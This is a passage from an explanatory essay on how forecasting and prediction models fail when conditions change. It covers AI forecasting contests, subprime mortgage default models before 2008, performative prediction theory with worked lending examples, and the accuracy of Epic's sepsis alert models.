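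In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) measured the value of current evidence more directly. They gave six models questions about past events, excluded any question that began before a model's cutoff, and supplied articles from a fixed archive, with everything after the forecast date hidden. The models chose the right answer 58.7% of the time without the archive and 68.8% with it. When the forecast date was one day before the outcome, accuracy rose to 74.7%. Asking a model to work through causes and effects without new information didn't help, with accuracy at 56.6%.

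Search doesn't always improve a forecast. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, the model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages. Search helps only if the pages contain useful evidence and the model can turn it into a good probability.

To forecast next month's average petrol price, a system whose training stopped a year ago can look up today's price, but it has to apply a relation between today's price and next month's average that it learned from earlier years. If a war makes prices much more volatile, the system can read about the war and widen its forecast range, relying on how earlier wars affected prices. New evidence can replace one outdated assumption, but the system needs another relation from the past to interpret that evidence.

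The evidence must also remain as reliable as it was. Polls, official statements and market prices are useful because they matched outcomes to a known degree in the past. Market prices might become less informative if most traders were AI systems that looked at one another's prices. Similarly, a correction for overconfidence works only while the model stays overconfident by about the same amount.

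The mix of questions can also change. A prompt that favours the status quo suits Metaculus, where about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve to no. If question writers began choosing events with even odds, the same prompt could make forecasts too low, even if the world had not changed.

The contests don't show how long these relations last in one set of weights, because developers keep replacing the models. Entrants in the spring FutureEval contest could update their bots during the season, and the ten best-placed entrants who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. Models that nobody updates lose accuracy on later text and images, and Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that the same happens with forecasting.

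### Weeks and months, but not yet years

Nearly all the evidence for parity comes from short-range forecasts. The spring FutureEval questions opened between January and April 2026, and the answers were known by the end of May. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the ForecastBench questions with known answers mostly had the shortest horizons.

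Events further ahead are harder to forecast because current news contains less information about them. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, three models that could search the archive were right 62–65% of the time early in the forecasting period and 77–80% on the day before the outcome.

An outdated relation also reduces accuracy more when the forecast horizon is long. Suppose a system has learned that a certain kind of ceasefire has a 3% chance of collapsing in any month, but conditions have changed and the true chance is now 6%. The mistake adds the squared difference between the two probabilities to the system's expected Brier score.

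| Months ahead | System's probability that the ceasefire holds | True probability | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 89% | 78% | 0.011 |
| 12 | 69% | 48% | 0.047 |

The same error is about 50 times as harmful over a year as over a month. A contest with a hundred questions about the next few weeks almost certainly wouldn't reveal it. The system might correct the rate if it found reports of several recent collapses, but someone who needs a one-year forecast today can't wait for those reports.

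People also find distant events harder to forecast. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that human judgement is still better than AI over periods of years, although good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

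A somewhat longer test will begin in early 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces about 35 questions with answers due by the end of that year. AI systems can compete for the prizes, and Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts for every question.

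## Mortgage default models before the 2007–2008 crisis

Mortgage lenders need forecasts that reach years ahead, and their own decisions affect who ends up in the data. Before the financial crisis, US investors and rating agencies relied on statistical models to estimate how many subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit histories, would default. The models forecast far too few defaults. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, trace part of the error to a change in how lenders chose borrowers. The theory and figures below come from the paper's 2009 draft.

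### Why the same credit score came to mean more risk

Lenders can gather two kinds of information about an applicant. Hard information, such as the FICO credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, is easy to record and check. FICO scores mostly run from 500 to 800, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Soft information is difficult to document. For example, a loan officer might learn that an applicant's job is insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan statement about the study, also lists upcoming expenses as soft information.

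Gathering soft information costs money. A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to gather it anyway, because the lender bears the loss when a borrower defaults. But lenders were selling more and more of their loans for securitisation, in which a financial firm bundles many loans and sells investors claims on the payments. Investors could check only the hard information, so they would pay the same price for any two loans that looked alike on paper.

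Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty are sound and have a 5% chance of default, while 20 are in financial trouble and have a 40% chance. An interview reveals which is which. If a lender interviews everyone and turns down the 20, 5% of its borrowers default. If it skips the interviews and lends to all 100, 12% default. A model fitted to the first lender's records would predict a 5% default rate for this credit score, less than half the rate among the second lender's borrowers.

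The more of its loans a lender sells, the less it saves by interviewing applicants. Suppose each loan to a troubled borrower costs its owner $10,000 on average, and an interview costs $500. If we ignore any profit from selling loans, interviews save $2,000 per applicant for a lender that keeps every loan, $1,400 for one that sells 30% of its loans, and $300 for one that sells 85%. Only the last amount is less than the cost of an interview, so only that lender stops interviewing. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans for securitisation in 1997 and about 85% in 2006.

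In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, lenders likewise gather soft information when they sell few loans and rely on hard information alone when they sell many. This happens even though investors understand the lenders' incentives and therefore pay less for the loans.

In the example with 100 applicants, each type of borrower, sound or troubled, is as likely to default as before. The change would be covariate shift if the data recorded each borrower's type, but it is concept drift if the data include only credit scores.

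Nobody outside the lender can observe soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. They used about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans from 1997–2006. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the relative size of the loan explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, so other information could have had a large influence. By 2006 they explained 50%. Interest rates also converged among borrowers with the same credit score, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. This pattern fits the theory, because soft information should matter most for borrowers with low scores.

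### A model fitted to loans from 1997–2000

In their main test, a backtest, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997–2000. The regression turns a weighted sum of a loan's characteristics into a probability of default. These characteristics included the credit score, the relative size of the loan, the interest rate, the type of mortgage and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and predicted which loans from 2001–2006 would default within two years. Lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans in the earlier period and about 70% in the later one.

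| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The true figure for 2006 is probably higher, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

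The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score on new loans rose from 611 to 639, and higher scores had previously meant safer borrowers. The actual default rate fell only slightly. Anyone relying on the model would have thought that subprime lending was becoming much less risky.

The errors were largest for loans where soft information should matter most. Among loans from 2006, the shortfall was about 8 percentage points larger for a borrower whose credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 percentage points larger if the loan covered an extra 10% of the house's value. The researchers also fitted separate models to loans with full and limited documentation, using all earlier years. The shortfall for 2006 was 9.8 percentage points for loans with full documentation and 20.1 for those with limited documentation. But the two kinds of loan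 had similar errors in 2001 and 2002, and the gap appeared only in 2003.

A model that was poor from the start would also have made errors before securitisation grew rapidly. To check this, Rajan and colleagues used the earliest loans with limited documentation to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. In each year, the predicted default rate was about 1 percentage point below the actual rate of 11–12%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

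Retraining on all loans from 1997–2005 reduced the shortfall for 2006 from 25.5 points to 15.1. Even this result overstates the benefit of retraining because of temporal leakage. A forecaster at the start of 2006 could not have known which loans from 2005 would default within two years.

By the end of 2004, however, the two-year outcomes of every loan from 2001 and 2002 were known, and default rates were 4 to 5 percentage points above the predictions. A lender or rating agency that made this comparison could have seen, before the worst loans were issued, that the old relationship was failing.

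The rating agencies seem to have missed or ignored the model's underprediction of defaults. Securitisation divides the payments from a bundle of loans into slices, and the safest slice, rated AAA, takes losses only after the others. If the agencies had expected the extra defaults, they would have required more protection for the AAA slices of bundles where the model's shortfall was large. Rajan and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between the shortfall and the amount of protection. From July 2007, an index that tracked the cost of insuring AAA subprime slices fell about 45% in eight months. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

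### House prices and other explanations

Falling house prices are the most obvious rival explanation. A borrower in difficulty can usually repay the loan by selling the house if it has gained value, but not if it is worth less than the loan. National house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans made in 2004 or before therefore went through their first two years without a national fall in prices, yet the model missed over half of the defaults on loans from 2004.

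For later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan began. Nobody could have known this change when the loan was made, so the test overstates how much house prices could have helped a real forecaster. With all earlier years in the training data, the shortfall fell from 8.3 points to 4.9 for loans from 2005 and from 15.1 to 6.1 for loans from 2006. House prices therefore account for about 40% of the error for 2005 loans and 60% for 2006 loans.

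The remaining error may still include some effect of house prices. State averages understate the falls in some towns. Most of the training loans also came from years of rising prices, so the model had to extrapolate to estimate the effect of a fall. That estimate would be too low if defaults rise sharply once a house is worth less than the loan.

Rajan and colleagues also considered whether securitisation gave lenders cheaper funding, which would have made loans to riskier borrowers profitable. Interest rates for a given credit score should then have become more varied, since riskier borrowers would pay more, but they became less varied. The researchers also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores before applying. If so, scores should have dropped soon after borrowers got the loan, especially among those with low scores. But in a separate set of loans, such drops were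 more common among borrowers with high scores.

The evidence that securitisation caused the change is still indirect. Every loan in the main data had been securitised, and the researchers did not know what share of its loans each lender sold, so they could only compare one year with another. Anything else that changed gradually between 1997 and 2006 could have contributed. Related evidence is disputed. Other researchers noticed that defaults jump at certain credit scores and suggested that lenders checked applicants above those scores less carefully because their loans were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders adopted these cut-offs because of guidelines from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the jumps are therefore not evidence that securitisation made lenders careless.

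In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) found a broader problem using data on millions of mortgages from 2004–2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders had kept. Models fitted to one period predicted defaults in other periods badly, even after the private securitisation market that Rajan and colleagues studied collapsed around 2008. This was true of logistic regression and of machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

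Kiefer and Mayock argue that the same recorded facts about a loan lead to different outcomes at different times. A loan that is large relative to the house's value, for example, is much riskier just before house prices fall than just before they rise. Data on household finances gave their explanation some support. Training on loans from a mix of economic conditions made logistic regression more stable but barely helped the random forest.

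These results show that default models can fail without a boom in private securitisation, but securitisation may still have done harm between 2001 and 2006. The results also do not obviously explain why interest rates came to depend so heavily on hard information. House prices, lenders' incentives and other economic changes probably all contributed to the models' failure, though how much lenders' incentives contributed remains uncertain.

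### From the Lucas critique to performative prediction

Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. A relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another, because it comes from people's decisions, which depend on the policy. In the standard example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so the old relation may disappear.

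In Fagan's example, the families who move in behind a new dam are responding to a policy in the same way. In the mortgage market, the link between credit scores and defaults depended on lenders' interviews, which depended on who would own the loan. This also creates a problem for regulators, because under the international banking rules known as Basel II, the capital a bank had to hold depended partly on default models, and banks and lenders could respond to those rules in ways that made the models wrong.

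Performative prediction is a special case in which people respond to the prediction itself. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two ways this can happen at a bank. If a model rates a customer as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could account for this by predicting default risk separately for each interest rate. Customers may also change their payment habits to look safer to the model, which is harder to correct for.

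Subprime lending fits this description only in part. Lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the information investors and their models used. But the study measured what happened as lenders sold more loans, not the effect of any particular model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The deployment distribution therefore depends on which model the developer chooses. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the cases that arise while it is in use:

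PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a case and ℓ is the loss. Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of good model:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the distribution that this model produces. Retraining on the new data gives the same model back.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the distribution that it would itself produce.

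### Retraining that settles

Suppose a bank publishes an estimate θ of the share of borrowers who will default, and other lenders use it to set interest rates. A higher estimate leads to higher rates and more defaults, so the default rate that follows is

0.06 + 0.4θ.

Before the bank publishes anything, 6% of borrowers default. The bank fits its first model to these records and publishes 6%. Interest rates then rise, and 8.4% of borrowers default. The bank retrains the model and publishes 8.4%, and 9.36% default. The next two default rates are 9.74% and 9.90%, and the sequence approaches 10%, where the published and actual rates match.

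The 10% estimate is performatively stable. It exactly matches the default rate, but it also helped cause that rate, since only 6% would have defaulted without it. A backtest on recent loans would show no error.

Economists discussed this possibility long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern believed that economic forecasts could not be valid because they affect the events they forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani later argued that forecasters can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes, as the 10% forecast does in the bank's case.

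The performatively optimal estimate is different. If the loss is squared error, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.06 + 0.28θ + 0.2θ².

The expected squared error is lowest at θ = 0, among estimates between 0 and 1. If the bank announces that nobody will default, 6% of borrowers default and the error is 0.06. The accurate estimate of 10% has an error of 0.09. The false estimate has the lower error because it leads to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

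A low performative risk does not always help borrowers. Suppose announcing a predicted default rate θ made the actual rate 0.05 + 0.95θ. Announcing that everyone will default would then make everyone default, so the prediction would have no error. It would be both stable and optimal, and repeated retraining from a prediction of 5% would slowly lead to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes and still pass tests against those outcomes, then asks whether such predictors have any value.

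### When retraining converges

In the first example, each round of retraining cuts the estimate's distance from 10% by 60%, because the default rate moves only 0.4 points for each one-point change in the estimate. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result that uses three numbers.

The first, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. The second number, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. The third, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a larger γ means that each set of data points more firmly to one best model. If

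ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time. For squared error in the bank's example, β and γ are both 2, so the limit is 1. The response of 0.4 is well below it.

The condition can fail if the response is stronger than one-for-one. Suppose a high published estimate makes lenders much more selective, so that the default rate is 0.25 − 1.5θ, or zero if that figure is negative. An estimate of 10% is still stable, because 10% of borrowers would then default. But suppose the bank starts with an estimate of 9%.

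| Round | Published estimate | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 0% |

From then on, the estimate alternates between 0% and 25%. Each model fits the latest data perfectly but is badly wrong as soon as the bank publishes it. More data in each round would not help, because the problem is not sampling error.

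In this case, the bank could fix the problem by making smaller changes. If it moved its estimate only a fifth of the way towards the latest default rate each time, the gap between the estimate and 10% would halve every round. Smaller changes would not work if higher estimates raised defaults more than one-for-one, because each step would still move the estimate further from the stable one.

Some responses to a model's predictions make a stable model impossible. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower. Because the outcome switches at one half, no prediction matches the outcome that follows it.

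The framework still assumes that D(θ) can depend on the model but not on the date, so using the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution. A bank whose 10% estimate was stable during an economic boom could not count on it to remain stable in a recession.

### How strong is the response in real lending?

The theorem is useful to a bank only if the bank knows roughly how strongly people respond. In recent work on lending, researchers have mostly assumed a response and simulated the consequences.

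*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which a lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk. Safer borrowers are more sensitive to rates and leave when they rise, so the next model trains on a riskier group. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) takes starting credit scores from FICO data, then uses a formula to simulate how they change after the model makes its predictions, testing three strengths of response. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) tests a method for limiting errors in automatic credit approval, using real credit data and simulated applicants who adapt to improve their chances. All three studies show what would happen if people responded in a given way, but none measures how people respond in an actual market.

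A worked example in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows which quantities a bank would need to measure. The bank lends to everyone whose score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least θ. Getting a loan changes a person's chance of default on their debts by λ. If the bank moves the cut-off from θ to θ′, outcomes change only for people between the two, so

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ λB|θ − θ′|,

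where TV is the total variation distance and B is the highest density of scores at any point on the scale. (If a loan makes default less likely, λ stands for the size of the reduction.) Suppose scores are spread evenly, so that B is 1, and a loan raises the chance of default by 10 percentage points. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 affects a tenth of the applicants and shifts the distribution by at most 0.01. The error rate of any fixed predictor could then change by no more than one percentage point.

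The distribution of scores is easy to read from existing records, but the effect of a loan on default is much harder to estimate because people who got loans differ from those who did not.

### Why more history does not reveal the response

Suppose the bank has published an estimate of 6% every year, and 8.4% of borrowers have defaulted every year. Its records fit at least three different responses:

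| Default rate as a function of the estimate | If the bank publishes 6% | If the bank publishes 8.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.084 (no response) | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.06 + 0.4θ | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.174 − 1.5θ | 8.4% | 4.8% |

Data from another million loans would make the 8.4% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between the three responses, because all three give the same result for everything the bank has done so far. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes this as an important obstacle to using historical data to predict outcomes under a future model. The subprime market had the same problem in 2000, because nobody had records of how lenders behaved when they sold 85% of their loans. Rajan and colleagues add that a longer history can make the problem worse by mixing data from periods when lenders behaved differently.

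If the bank had published different estimates in different years, it could compare the default rates that followed. But interest rates, employment and house prices would also have changed, and any of these might explain the difference.

A randomised experiment deals with that problem. Suppose the bank assigns a default estimate of 6% to 10,000 randomly chosen loans and 10% to another 10,000 over the same period, and the default rates turn out to be 8.4% and 10.0%. Raising the estimate by 4 percentage points raised the default rate by 1.6 points, a response of 0.4. If the loans are independent, the margin of error is about ±0.2, so the response is very probably weaker than one-for-one. The bank then has good reason to expect that its estimates will settle with retraining, at least near this range.

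The experiment could take years, and it can miss responses that involve a whole market. If a lender sold a few extra loans as part of a trial, its staff would probably keep interviewing everyone. They might stop only when the lender was selling most of its loans, and an experiment that large would itself change the market.

A causal model, which describes how people's decisions produce the data, can help where no experiment is possible. The theory of lenders' incentives implies that when lenders sell a larger share of their loans, more borrowers with a given credit score will default. It also implies that prediction errors will be largest for borrowers with low scores, large loans and little documentation. Someone could have worked this out in 2000 without any data from the boom. Rajan and colleagues published their version after the crisis, when they already knew that defaults had soared,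 so their study does not prove that anyone would have trusted the theory in advance. The theory also doesn't predict how many extra defaults there will be. Rajan and colleagues recommend assessing risk very cautiously during such a change, until enough new data have accumulated.

Causal models can also help assess whether a bank should use a prediction at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models with each other but not with using no model. In the example of the bank whose estimates settle at 10%, a comparison with using no model shows that publishing an accurate estimate raises the default rate by 4 percentage points.

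## Hospital sepsis alerts in changing conditions

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids make death less likely, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Sepsis alerts predict this, and staff act on the predictions. Anyone who relies on the alerts assumes that the signs that preceded sepsis in earlier patients still precede it in new ones, and that staff still record and treat those signs as they used to.

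### From a patient's record to an alarm

About every 15 minutes, a program reads each patient's electronic record, including vital signs, test results and medicines, and computes a risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, staff receive an alarm and decide whether to examine or treat the patient. Lowering the threshold raises the alert's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger it) but lowers its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger it).

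Hundreds of US hospitals have used a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which makes medical records software. Epic released the first version in 2018. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe it as a logistic regression that Epic fitted to records from three health care organisations. Scores run from 0 to 100, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The University of Michigan's hospital, which was not one of the three organisations, chose 6.

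In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

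The burden on staff depends on how they use the alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, they would evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. The alerts added little to ordinary care. They identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed received antibiotics in time.

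Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. The hospital stays all predate the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't explain the low accuracy.

### The suspension of April 2020

The Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI switched off the sepsis-alert model in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, attributes the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed the hospital's patients. The pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

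Nurses had complained about the number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked these complaints in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

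Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average and explains part of the higher share. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts need a different explanation, such as the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts weren't necessarily false. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite the large difference in alerts. But even a correct alert may not help much if it starts a routine the hospital designed for bacterial infections.

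### How alerts multiply

More sepsis alone would not have doubled the alerts. In the 2018–2019 data from Michigan, the model triggered an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. If these rates stay fixed and a share π of patients have sepsis, the share with an alert is

0.33π + 0.17(1 − π).

When 7% of patients have sepsis, this gives alerts for 18% of all patients. Doubling the share with sepsis raises that only to 19%, and if every patient had sepsis it would be 33%.

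However, alerts can double if the hospital fills with patients who often trigger false alarms. Suppose a hospital has ordinary patients and patients with a serious viral infection, and 5% of each group have sepsis. The sensitivity is 60% in both groups. The specificity is 95% for ordinary patients but only 60% for those with a viral infection, because fever and fast breathing raise their scores. These rates all stay the same when an epidemic begins.

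| | Before the epidemic | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 900 | 360 |
| Patients with a viral infection | 100 | 300 |
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 33 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 20 |
| False alerts, ordinary patients | 43 | 17 |
| False alerts, viral infection | 38 | 114 |
| All alerts | 111 | 151 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 11% | 23% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 27% | 13% |

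The hospital has a third fewer patients and fewer cases of sepsis, but 36% more alerts. The alerts' overall specificity falls from 91.5% to 79%, although it is unchanged within each group.

This change is covariate shift if the record shows which patients have the virus, but concept drift if it shows only that they have a fever. Epic's model dated from 2018, so it could not have had an input for COVID-19. Data from earlier influenza seasons could have shown how the model scored patients with a viral fever, but not how many such patients would arrive in 2020. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, likewise concludes that nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so developers could adjust their models only afterwards.

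### Patients, records and treatment

A hospital's data can also change even if its patients stay the same. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy dropped suddenly after the hospital switched to new record software, which stored identical measurements in a slightly different form. In another of their examples, the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the recorded death rate among patients with sepsis fell.

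Treatment changes the data too. Models that predict heart disease became inaccurate as more people took statins, which lower the risk. Someone with the same age, weight and blood pressure as a patient from the training data was now less likely to fall ill.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of record-keeping separately from the other changes. The model, also at Michigan, predicted infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* rather than sepsis. The researchers trained it on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021, it scored patients every day from a live data feed, without showing the scores to staff. The researchers later ran it again on those 2020–21 stays, using the fuller and tidier records in the hospital's research database.

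| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The AUROC rose by 0.005 with the change of year and fell by 0.016 with the switch to the live feed. Both differences could be due to chance, since only 157 patients had infections in the first year and 188 in the second. The Brier score worsened almost entirely with the change of year. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its probabilities were further off, and they had not been good in the first year either. Only 0.7% of patients in the second year had an infection, so a forecast of zero for everyone would have had a Brier score of 0.007.

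The live feed failed completely on 10 days, and its medication histories were incomplete. Replacing those histories with the database's version raised the AUROC for the first half of the period from 0.769 to 0.787. The two versions differ partly because staff correct a record for days after the event, for example by cancelling an order or changing a prescription's end date. A backtest on the corrected record therefore contains mild temporal leakage.

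Ötles and colleagues put changes in patients and changes in treatment into one category, so their method can't distinguish them. To separate them, a hospital would need to compare similar patients before and after a treatment change.

### Scores that reflect what staff already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics. These orders enter the patient's record, and the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the score could rise because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

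Kamran and colleagues examined this using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. For the strictest test, they kept only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis.

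| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the alerts were about as accurate as picking patients at random. This matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

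Some of the fall comes from having less information early in a stay. The researchers checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two tests, a smaller drop than the Epic model's. So the shortage of early data probably explains much of the Epic model's decline, and its use of staff decisions explains some of the rest.

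A model trained on doctors' orders also depends on doctors continuing to order the same things for the same reasons. If a hospital began testing every new patient for lactate, a model in which a lactate order raised the risk score would give higher scores even though patients were no sicker. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did.

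### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested locally trained versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. They set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

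| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model scored the same visits in the background and did worse than the new model everywhere, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. So the earlier finding that the alerts merely followed the doctors doesn't apply to the new version.

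The new model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition before the model could score them reliably. The study left these patients out and didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

The model's measured accuracy depends on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham health system. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. Under the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, so this version may still depend partly on what staff already suspect.

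Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each correct one. For patients with sepsis, that score was the highest in the eight hours before onset, which can't be picked out until the time of onset is known. When they judged each hourly prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

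Some competing systems reportedly raise fewer false alarms. The 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* reports that about 27% of alerts were correct for a system called TREWS across five hospitals, and 32–36% in an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model. The studies used different patients and methods, so these figures don't show which system is better.

There is little evidence on how long the new model stays accurate. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on visits from January to May 2023 and found no decline in accuracy between March and August 2024. Those were fairly ordinary months, so a hospital can't infer from the result how accurate the model would be in another pandemic.

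### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

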